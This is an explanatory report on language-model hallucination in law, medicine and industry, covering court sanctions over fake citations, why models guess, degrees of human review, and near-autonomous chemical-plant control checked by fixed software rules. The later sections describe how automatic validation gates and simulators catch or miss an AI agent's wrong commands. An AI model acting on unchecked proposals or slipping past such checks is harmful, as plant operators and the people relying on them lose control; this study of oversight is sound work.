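# Human review and autonomous operation of language-model tools in specialised industries

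## What hallucination, human review and autonomy mean in professional work

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text, one word or word fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Lawyers use them to draft court briefs, doctors to write up consultations, and engineers and financial analysts to prepare instructions and reports. The drafts usually read well, but some contain statements that are false or that the source document does not support, and nothing in the prose distinguishes them from the rest. Anyone who introduces this software into professional work therefore has to decide when a qualified person must check the output before it takes effect and when it can go out unchecked.

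### Hallucination and its two forms

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it relies on. Some writers dislike the word. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that it suggests madness, when the model is only guessing, as students do on a multiple-choice test. But courts and AI companies use the word, and no alternative has caught on.

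In professional work, it helps to sort hallucinations by what a checker finds when looking up the source. If the reference is fabricated, the cited case, paper, rule or software package does not exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court in which a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a database of court decisions about such errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases and a $5,000 fine in June 2023.

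Content is unsupported when the model cites a real source for a claim that the source does not contain. In November 2025 a New York court publicly censured a lawyer in *Matter of Matos*, where Charlotin counts three misrepresented cases. In May 2026 a US judge fined another lawyer $1,000. A clerk had caught invented quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the rulings or misrepresented them, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

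Both kinds of hallucination also occur in medicine. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how to adjust a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. If the answer cites a guideline that no health authority issued, the reference is fabricated. If it cites a real guideline but gives a dose that the guideline does not contain, the content is unsupported. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) uses MedHallu, a set of medical test questions. Each question comes with a passage of background knowledge, one correct answer and one hallucinated answer, so that a checker can test which answer the passage supports. Some hallucinations include no citation. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which turned incomplete clinical prompts into fluent prescriptions that had no basis.

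An invented source is much quicker to catch than a real one that doesn't support the claim. A search of a legal database shows in seconds whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to learn whether it supports the sentence in the brief. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors. Models answer questions on law, medicine and research with citations, and a claim counts as hallucinated if either the reference or the content fails. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to check a little over 120 of the models' claims by hand, all from ten answers about research papers, because they had to understand the papers first. Some courts now ask lawyers for both checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule under which filings must verify that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited".

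Faults other than hallucination can make output bad, and they need different fixes. One is the omission of a material fact, such as a penicillin allergy from a clinical note. Every sentence in that note can be true and well sourced, so a count of hallucinations will not include the omission.

Retrieval failure affects systems that search for documents and give them to the model to answer from. The search returns an irrelevant or outdated document, and the model summarises it accurately. A reviewer who compares the answer with that document will see that they match and miss the mistake. A reasoning error is a wrong step from correct premises, such as when a model has the right body weight and dose per kilogram but multiplies them incorrectly.

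Researchers do not all define hallucination the same way. Fan and colleagues exclude retrieval errors, stale training data and faulty reasoning from their definition, while Lamba and colleagues include logical contradictions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which Fan and colleagues would presumably class as faulty reasoning. Two published hallucination rates may differ solely because of the definitions used.

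### Why language models hallucinate

The most discussed explanation of hallucination comes from Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, who published it in September 2025. It starts with pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text and becomes able to continue any text in a likely way. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the training text did not contain the date, the model has no basis for ranking it above 364 others, but it still gives a date because that is the likely way to finish the sentence. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

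They make this precise by tying the writing of text to a sorting task. Take a list in which half the entries are valid statements and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Use the model as a sorter: label a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. Then

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (share of the list sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart, at that threshold, from the frequencies in the training text. Both corrections are small for facts such as birthdays, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones and ordinary pretraining keeps δ low. A model that cannot distinguish true dates from false ones will therefore also write false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the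 pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Professional work involves many facts that few texts repeat, such as the holding of a minor case or a footnote in a little-used guideline. Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain (decline to answer or say "I don't know") when asked about a wholly invented paper or artwork than about a real but obscure one. They suspect that obscure items leave just enough trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile. Invented references fit the theory less well, since the title of a real publication often appears in many places. The later, peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledges this and adds another cause, which is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

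Training after this stage could teach a model to abstain more, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If benchmarks deducted L points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

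In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer right answers. The share of right answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer seeking a high place on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would drop the safeguard. When the scoring deducted a point for each error, the same safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

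In their published reply *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this account. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, only continues text. It stores statistical associations between words and cannot detect when it lacks the facts. Rewards may train it to output "I don't know" in certain contexts, but they regard this as just another pattern of words. They propose a "Licensing Oracle" outside the model that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the answer if the check fails. They report that it stopped every false answer in their experiments.

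The claim that incentives cannot help a model decide when to abstain goes too far. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded for abstaining during training gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially the larger ones. The oracle works only where somebody has already entered the relevant facts in a database, which is feasible for drug interactions but much harder for the meaning of a court ruling.

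*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. That is true, but a clinic also needs answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position that fits the evidence better. It argues that some hallucination is built in, and that the way models are scored and human raters' preference for confident answers both increase it. Anyone who uses a current model for professional work should expect some hallucinations, at rates that depend heavily on the task.

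### How much a person checks

People use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement that involves a person. In the strict sense it means full review, in which a qualified person checks and approves every output before it takes effect. Other arrangements provide progressively less oversight: escalation, sampled review, monitoring with a power to stop the tool, and finally no oversight.

Repeat prescriptions, which a pilot in the US state of Utah has already handed to an AI system, show the differences. In a hypothetical case, a patient asks for three more months of a blood-pressure drug that requires regular kidney tests. The system reads the record and drafts a renewal with a note that the kidney test in March was normal, although no test was done that month.

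Under full review, the draft waits until a doctor opens it. The doctor compares the note with the record, finds no test, orders one and holds the renewal. This assumes that the doctor opens the record. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, course material on building such systems, separates review, which checks quality, from approval, which keeps the authority with a person. A doctor who signs forty renewals in ten minutes has approved them but probably hasn't reviewed them. According to the same material, judging work done by other people or machines is tiring, and tired people judge badly.

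With escalation, the system renews most prescriptions by itself and passes a case to the doctor when a rule or a confidence score indicates that it should not decide alone. One such rule might send a doctor every patient without a kidney test in the past year. If the model's note lists a normal result from March but the laboratory's database has no test, the rule works only if it checks the database. The doctor then gets the case before anything reaches the pharmacy. If the rule relies on the note instead, the renewal goes through without the doctor seeing it.

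In sampled review, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reads perhaps one in twenty renewals the following week. This patient's renewal probably won't be in the sample, and even if it is, the patient will have been taking the tablets for days before a doctor reads it. Sampling helps later patients more, because if several sampled notes mention tests that never took place, the clinic learns that the system has a fault and can correct it.

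A clinician who monitors the system and can stop it watches overall figures, such as renewals per hour, the share of refusals and the number of worried calls from pharmacists, and switches the system off if they look wrong. The clinician does not routinely read individual renewals, and one invented kidney test does not change the overall figures. Without oversight, nobody at the clinic is responsible for checking, and the error is discovered only if the pharmacist or patient happens to notice it, or the patient falls ill.

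Organisations can combine these arrangements. In near-autonomous operation, for example, most outputs take effect without prior human approval, while people handle escalated cases and audit samples of the rest. The fairest comparison with full review uses the residual error rate, which is the share of outputs still wrong after all human and automatic checks.

Aalto University suggests deciding how much human review to require by asking how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the task needs professional judgement or accountability, and whether it affects a person's rights, access or safety. Prescribing calls for caution on nearly all of these counts. Even so, a doctor can cancel the renewal of a familiar drug, which is not possible with an operation that has already taken place.

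### Two things called a domain-specific model

Much of the case for autonomy rests on "domain-specific" models, a phrase that covers two different kinds of software. One is the adapted language model, which has had further training on a field's texts or answers from a curated collection of them. Legal research assistants that draw on a library of case law are an example. They are still language models, and the reasons for guessing still apply. UNC Law Library notes that legal research systems with retrieval do hallucinate. In July 2025, a Colorado court imposed a $6,000 sanction in *Coomer v. Lindell* over a filing with four invented cases. Charlotin lists Westlaw's AI, a legal research product, among the tools used, along with ChatGPT, Claude and four others. The errors cannot be attributed to any one of the seven tools, but including a specialist product did not keep the invented cases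 out of the filing.

A specialised model, such as a chemical-plant simulator, a scheduling optimiser, a forecasting model or a drug-interaction checker, calculates or looks things up rather than generating language. Bad data or a poor equation can make it wrong, but it does not fabricate a court case as a language model can. A language model can call such a system by turning a doctor's question into a query and the result back into prose, and it can make an error at either step. If it leaves a medicine out of the query, the interaction checker can correctly report no conflict among the rest but miss one involving the omitted medicine.

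Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites a study in which ChatGPT, connected to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha, still failed problems that average high-school students would find easy. Models have become far better at mathematics since the early versions of ChatGPT, so those failures may well be gone. But even a perfect calculator can't help if the model gives it the wrong calculation. For the same reason, a drug-interaction checker's good safety record is weak evidence about a chatbot trained on medical textbooks, although vendors can describe both as domain-specific.

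### The three views

People who accept most of the above still disagree about how much review professional work needs. Some hold that a qualified person should check every output, since any output may contain a hallucination and somebody has to answer for it. Others would build systems from specialised models so that little review is needed. One reason, given by Storchan (2026) in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur ses hallucinations*, is that longer tasks involve more separate claims to check, and human checking does not keep up. A third view is that people should review only the doubtful or dangerous cases. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how often current systems err on real tasks, how many of those errors a reviewer catches, how well a system can identify its own doubtful outputs, and what has happened where organisations reduced review. Measurement can narrow those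 questions, but it cannot settle who should answer for a mistake in work that nobody reviewed.

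## The case for a professional checking every output

Judges make the bluntest case for full review, since they keep receiving briefs that nobody reviewed. "Just do your job and read the cases. Come on!" said Scott Schlegel, a judge on the American Bar Association's task force on AI, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, set a formal standard in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a 2026 ruling in a dispute over a fireworks show. No paper in any court, its judges wrote, should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". They fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*

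Legal professional bodies also support human review. George Cardona, chief trial counsel of the State Bar of California, told Straight Arrow News that lawyers "remain responsible for their work product" whether or not they use AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its first ethics opinion on the subject, calls for human oversight and fact-checking. Carey Wood, a California litigator who uses AI, says she can do so "only because I already possess legal knowledge".

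The argument behind these demands has four premises. A hallucination looks like a correct answer. Only someone who reads the source can tell them apart. The client or patient who bears the consequences cannot check the source. The professional who signs the work cannot delegate the duty to check it to another person or a tool. If all four hold, a qualified person has to check every output before it takes effect. A tool's good average record would not change that, because nobody knows in advance which output will be wrong.

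### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In a ruling on 5 February 2026 in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan gave an unusually full account of a lawyer who skipped the check. Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement and unfair competition. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of the sellers, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited in it did not exist.

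Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the faulty citations within two days and emailed Feldman a list of them. The list included eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. Feldman asked MacMull to check his next draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the judge.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. Feldman's response invoked the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ChatGPT case, that came from an online article about the case. In August, two weeks before a hearing on sanctions, he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case. He had meant to cite a real case, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter.

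Feldman testified at the hearing about how he had checked the original brief. He said he had not had time to visit a law library to use a full legal database. He ran some of his arguments through vLex, a research platform with AI features, then put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then ran it through AI once more. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and suggested that the software had introduced the errors at some point during these three rounds.

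Failla did not believe the lawyer. She found that AI had invented the citations and that he had never verified them. She added that even by his account he had broken Rule 11, because he had submitted cases without reading them. Under that federal rule, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law. She struck out his filings and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence.

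On 9 October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59. Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practises alone and has limited means, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's commentary on the two rulings, *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). Feldman had argued that MacMull's investigative work was unnecessary. Failla replied that courts now depend on lawyers to report one another's faulty citations.

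Feldman is an extreme case, and Failla chose the harshest penalty because he persisted after several warnings. Most lawyers who make this mistake stop when someone catches them, or at least try to. The ruling is useful for the wider argument because she found that the violation was his failure to read the cases, whatever software he had used.

### Telling a false citation from a real one

Legal citations all follow the same format, so a model can easily produce one for a case that never existed. Charlotin told AFP that no lawyer knows every past case and that a lawyer can only tell whether a citation is real by checking it.

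Unsupported content can look even more convincing, as in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with 40 years' experience and no disciplinary record, was appealing a drug defendant's sentencing enhancement for a leadership role. A member of his staff uploaded the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal research service Westlaw, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours.

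The brief cited only real authorities, but three of its quotations appear in none of them. According to one, the court held that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". The wording was plausible for an appeal court, and the brief gave a page number for it. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed the enhancement in that earlier case, when the court had upheld it. Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft, so these errors remained after six hours of editing.

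Readers sometimes notice signs that a machine wrote a text, but those signs don't help them find the false citations in it. The judges in *Farris* first grew suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a brief still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text".

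Knowledge of the field helps more. The last nonexistent case Feldman cited was supposedly from the federal courts in Washington, DC, although he was discussing New York state law. Failla thought that such a mismatch should give any reasonable lawyer pause. A hallucination therefore looks like a correct answer in form, but it does not always fit the argument around it.

Software can catch many errors, so the next premise, that only someone who reads the source can detect them, is too strong. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Fabricated cases made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Software can catch the fabricated cases and most of the false quotations, which leaves the misrepresentations for a human reader. Misrepresentations probably make up more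 than 26% of all errors, because a judge or an opponent will spot a fabricated case sooner than a misdescribed one.

Asking a chatbot to do the checking is much riskier than looking up the case. In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana fined a lawyer who had left Claude to correct its own invented quotations, and the lawyer also had to take a three-hour course. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," the judge wrote. In August a self-represented litigant in Connecticut consulted four AI platforms and still filed four fabricated citations. Bryan Sugar, the litigator who recounts that case in Mondaq (2026), advises colleagues never to rely on a second AI tool to check the first.

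Sugar's advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of anecdotes about people who got caught, and nobody counts the bad citations that a second tool removed. Feldman's account of three rounds of AI review would be the most striking anecdote, but the judge doubted it. Charlotin is testing his own AI tool to spot hallucinations before lawyers file them, though he does not promise it will be free of mistakes.

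### Clients who cannot check

Feldman's client, Affable, lost the lawsuit because of his conduct. Failla relied on a Supreme Court rule that a lawyer's acts bind the client, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable's remedy is now presumably a malpractice suit. Farris, who could not afford a lawyer, had to wait while the court found him a new one to write new briefs. Hallucinations can also concern the facts of a case. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after an appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

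People who represent themselves in court account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database, according to a count by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. This supports the premise that laypeople such as clients cannot verify the work themselves. But a rule that a professional must check every output protects only people who have a professional, so it does not help someone who turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer.

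Even a large and well-staffed client can miss the errors. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on the welfare system, for which it had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Neither the firm nor the department caught these errors before publication. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed them and raised the alarm because the invented works were attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reports.

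Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, report that a corrected version of Deloitte's report appeared on the department's website on the Friday before a long weekend, with more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes removed. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte eventually refunded over A$97,000, a little more than a fifth of the contract's value.

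Deloitte disclosed in the new version that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* points out that the firm did not directly blame the model for the errors. Rudge called them hallucinations, and invented papers by real academics are typical of a language model. Deloitte and the department both maintain that the findings and recommendations still stand, which would mean they did not depend much on the invented sources.

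Rudge happened to know the people whose work the report claimed to cite. Litigation depends less on luck, because the other side has a motive to look for mistakes and the judge can look too. Even these safeguards can fail. Straight Arrow News reports that two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings full of errors in 2025 after nobody had verified the AI's output. When a patient's record contains a kidney test that never took place, there is no opposing lawyer to look for the mistake. The case for checking output before it takes effect is therefore stronger in clinics than in courts, although courts have done the most to develop it.

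### A duty that stays with the professional

Courts have rejected most of the ways lawyers try to pass on the duty to check. Feldman left the checking to software. Howe left his staff to supervise CoCounsel's work, and the Sixth Circuit held that this fell short of his obligations as the lawyer of record. In Kansas, a federal judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 after one used ChatGPT and the other three signed without checking. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000, barred two of them from her district for two years, and warned local lawyers against "serving as a rubberstamp" for colleagues from elsewhere.

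Existing law already requires lawyers to check their filings. Rule 11 dates from 1937, and the federal appeals court in New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that it obliges lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief containing quotations and assertions that the case law did not support. Vaquill notes that the court had considered a special certification rule for AI and declined to adopt one. In Florida, by contrast, everyone who has signed a filing since 15 June 2026 certifies that they have verified any AI-generated content in it.

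The professional bodies are less absolute than the judges' language suggests. Under Formal Opinion 512, as quoted by Vaquill, the right amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances. The Sixth Circuit's standard covers papers that lawyers file in court, and it does not require anyone to verify a list of ideas that never leaves the office. It would also have allowed another attorney to supervise Howe's draft. The duty is therefore strict when work takes effect and looser before then, which is roughly how full review works in other professions.

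A duty to check determines whom a court will punish, but it does not show that a tired lawyer who reads 60 cases will find the false ones. Judges have little reason to measure how often such checks catch errors.

### Counting the cases

Charlotin's database contained 1,870 decisions on 11 August 2026, according to Mondaq, and Vaquill found 2,184 when it downloaded the list two months later. At the end of 2025 there had been about 712, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported. The growth does not come only from people without lawyers. Vaquill counted the US entries that involve a lawyer by year:

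| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

The list behind these figures is partly crowd-sourced, so it depends on people noticing a decision and sending it in. Some entries record a warning, and in others the use of AI is only alleged. Only 116 of the 587 entries for US lawyers note a professional sanction. Among entries that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000, although one Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, reached $110,204.

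The more serious problem is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. In 2026, 361 bad filings would be one in a hundred if US lawyers filed 36,100 AI-assisted documents, but about one in ten thousand if they filed 3.6 million. Charlotin warns that he tracks neither all fake citations nor all use of AI in court. The increase since 2023 could come from worse checking, many more lawyers using the tools, or judges and opponents learning what to look for. Probably all three contributed, but the count doesn't show how much each did.

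The database shows, at a minimum, that hundreds of lawyers with their licences and reputations at stake have signed filings with false citations that a few minutes of checking would have exposed. They were still doing so in 2026, three years after *Mata* made headlines around the world.

### Chatbots, skipped checks and legal research tools

A defender of more autonomous systems can accept nearly everything so far and still object that the court record provides little evidence about a system that experts have built for one field, with its own automatic checks. In almost all of these cases nobody checked the output, and the tool, where known, was usually a general chatbot. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Half of the cases that named a tool involved ChatGPT.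 On this view, the record shows what happens when a hurried lawyer with no research department misuses an unsuitable product.

A database of failures has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much review helps, let alone that a person must check every output. It also cannot rank the tools. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries for US lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product for lawyers, but nobody knows how much work lawyers do with each.

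*Farris* is the strongest reply, because the errors reached a federal appeals court even though CoCounsel is a specialist product from one of the best-known companies in legal research. The judges wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". One brief proves only that such errors can happen, but the judges also cited a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale as evidence that they were once common. The researchers put over 200 legal questions to three research tools in 2024, and the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

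The vendors disputed those figures and have since replaced or updated the products, so the rates are too old to apply to current tools. The study also did not cover CoCounsel in its present form. One of its examples is still relevant. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but when the researchers asked its tool about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it answered with a link to a real case. The link worked but the answer was wrong, so lawyers still need to read the linked cases even when the links are guaranteed. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and CoCounsel, itself tells lawyers to verify any material before they submit it to a court.

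However, the reply applies only to adapted language models. CoCounsel drafts prose from a legal library, and no calculation can settle whether a precedent supports an argument. Chemical-plant simulators and drug-interaction checkers do a different job, and *Farris* provides no evidence of how often they go wrong. Extending the lawyers' rule to every specialised industry requires other grounds.

Skipped checks can also be used to argue for or against full review. A supporter can say, as Schlegel does, that the lawyers should have done their job. But Feldman kept filing unchecked citations after a judge had warned him in writing, and Howe put in six hours and still missed three invented quotations. A safeguard that works only when busy people carry it out properly every time has its own error rate. Fines and public embarrassment have not yet reduced the number of cases.

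## The case for near-autonomous operation with specialised models

Supporters of near-autonomous operation point to the court cases as evidence that a check that depends on a busy person will sometimes fail. They would rather have software check for hallucinations before the system acts. In such a system, the language model interprets what people ask for and explains the results, while a specialised model works out the answer. Ordinary software then applies fixed rules, in the same way every time, to determine whether to carry it out. The language model can be wrong fairly often without doing damage, because its output is only a proposal. The argument does not depend on field-specific training making hallucinations rarer.

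Chemical plants offer the strongest case for near-autonomous operation because they already run largely without prior human approval. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant where eight automatic controllers each recalculate their output every minute, making 11,520 calculations a day without human approval. Eleven separate safety interlocks also act without approval, cutting the heating, stopping the feed or opening a vent when a temperature, pressure or level crosses a limit. Human operators mostly handle the rest, such as a failed pump, a deteriorating heat exchanger or several alarms at once.

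*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) points out that operators get little experience with rare faults, yet have to respond to them quickly amid a flood of alarms. It also cites an estimate that more than 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs could be unfilled by 2030. On this argument, full review makes the response wait for a tired or inexperienced person when delay does the most harm.

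InfoQ's *Beyond Chatbots* extends the reasoning to ordinary business, arguing that a logistics firm needs an optimised route schedule and has little use for a description of how to optimise routes. It proposes training specialised models on a company's past decisions and building the company's rules into the training. The article reports no tests, and it acknowledges that a model trained on poor decisions will repeat them unless the training also rewards better ones.

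### From a request to an action

A hypothetical request shows how the parts fit together. The plant in OperAItor turns isopropanol, an alcohol, into acetone. Vyas and Mercangöz report that its reactor normally runs at 335.7 kelvin (about 63°C) and converts 70% of the alcohol. Suppose an operator types, "Take the reactor down about five degrees, but keep conversion above 65%."

The language model translates the sentence into structured parameters, which are entries in a form with fixed fields. Here it should name the reactor's temperature controller, a new target temperature (the setpoint) of 331 K and a minimum conversion of 65%. If the request lacks something, the model can ask for it. Liu, Lin and colleagues use GPT-4 this way in *Physics-Informed Autonomous LLM Agents for Explainable Power Electronics Modulation Design* to help design the settings of power converters, the devices that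 link solar panels and batteries to the grid. GPT-4 chats with an engineer until it has the voltages, the power rating and the performance goals.

Software then passes the form to the specialised model. In the converter system, neural networks trained to satisfy the circuit's equations predict how a setting would perform, and an optimiser searches for the best setting. Twenty experts who tried the system completed designs over 33 times faster than with conventional methods. For the reactor, a simulator can predict the plant's next 30 minutes at the new setpoint. It would show the temperature falling, and conversion falling with it because this reaction slows as it cools.

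Next, fixed rules compare the plan with the plant's limits. The simplest rule is a range, which for the reactor's setpoint is 325 to 340 K. One of the stricter checks in OperAItor also uses the simulator's forecast to calculate a safety margin for each variable with an upper limit:

margin = (limit − predicted value) / (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit where an interlock acts. The rule rejects a plan if the forecast crosses a limit, or if the plan would leave the smallest margin more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action. The reactor's interlock acts at 348 K. A setpoint of 340 K is within the permitted range, but it would cut the temperature margin from 1 to 8/12.3, or 0.65, so the rule would reject it if everything else on the plant were normal. Cooling to 331 K moves the reactor away from that limit, so the rule would allow it.

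If the plan passes, software sends the new setpoint to the controller, which keeps adjusting the heating every minute. The interlocks can still override the controller. If the plan fails, the software returns the reasons and the language model generates another proposal. OperAItor allows up to four proposals in total. If they all fail, the system should either escalate to a person or leave the plant as it is; OperAItor leaves the plant as it is. Finally, the language model generates an explanation for the operator of what it changed and why.

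### Which hallucinations get through

The language model can make a mistake in the translation or in the explanation. With only the range check in place, five possible mistakes in the reactor example would turn out as follows:

| What the language model produces | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reactor controller, 58 (the right figure in Celsius, but the software expects kelvin) | Refused: outside 325–340 K |
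| A reactor controller that does not exist | Refused: no such controller |
| Column controller, 331 K | Accepted: the column has the same range |
| Reactor controller, 331 K, without the 65% minimum | Accepted: no rule mentions 65% |
| Reactor controller, 331 K, with a false reason | Accepted: no rule covers the explanation |

The plant's refused commands are comparable to citations of invented court cases. Software finds the mistake immediately by looking up the controller or the range.

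The command to the wrong controller is more worrying. After the reactor, the mixture flows to a distillation column, a tower that separates acetone from leftover alcohol. The controller for the temperature at the top of the column also accepts any value from 325 to 340 K, so a command meant for the reactor passes the column's range check. The command then changes the column's temperature and leaves the reactor hot.

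A simulator can catch this mistake if the software checks whether the reactor cools to 331 K. If it checks only that the plant stays clear of alarms and interlocks, the command may well pass. The goal also has to come from somewhere other than the faulty translation, because otherwise the software will check whether the column reaches 331 K, and it will. A simple remedy is to display the controller's name and current reading before anything changes, so that the operator can notice the word "column". That works, but it brings back human approval of every command.

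Strictly speaking, leaving out the 65% minimum is an omission. If the simulator predicts that conversion will fall to 62%, no rule will catch this, because the minimum appeared only in the operator's sentence. Engineers can write permanent limits into software, but they cannot anticipate every condition an operator may add on a given day.

A false explanation affects the plant only if somebody acts on it. If the language model sets the reactor correctly but wrongly attributes the high temperature to a stuck valve, a maintenance crew may spend the night looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If it reports that the reactor has cooled to 331 K when it is still at 334 K, the operator may start the next job too early.

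### Tests on simulated plants

OperAItor provides some of the best evidence for fixed checks. Vyas and Mercangöz tested the simulated plant in 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Without an agent (a language model that can take actions), the plant stopped in 18 of them, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With any of three small language models as the agent and some form of validation, it stopped in five to eight, and the agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss.

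With Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of the four models, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without validation and in seven with fixed checks on evidence, authority and procedure. When a second call to the same model judged the proposals instead, the plant stopped in 15. A model that proposes bad actions is probably also bad at judging them. With so few scenarios, the difference between 13 and 15 could easily be chance, but the difference between seven and 15 is less likely to be.

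The test conditions were favourable. The simulation paused while the language model worked out its answer, and the digital twin, a simulator that mirrors a particular plant, was an exact copy, which no real plant has. Even so, in four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, no single permitted action could have kept the plant running. Another simulation study, *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), reports failures of its own simulator-based check. One is "onset invisibility", presumably because a disturbance that has just begun barely shows in the readings used to start the simulation.

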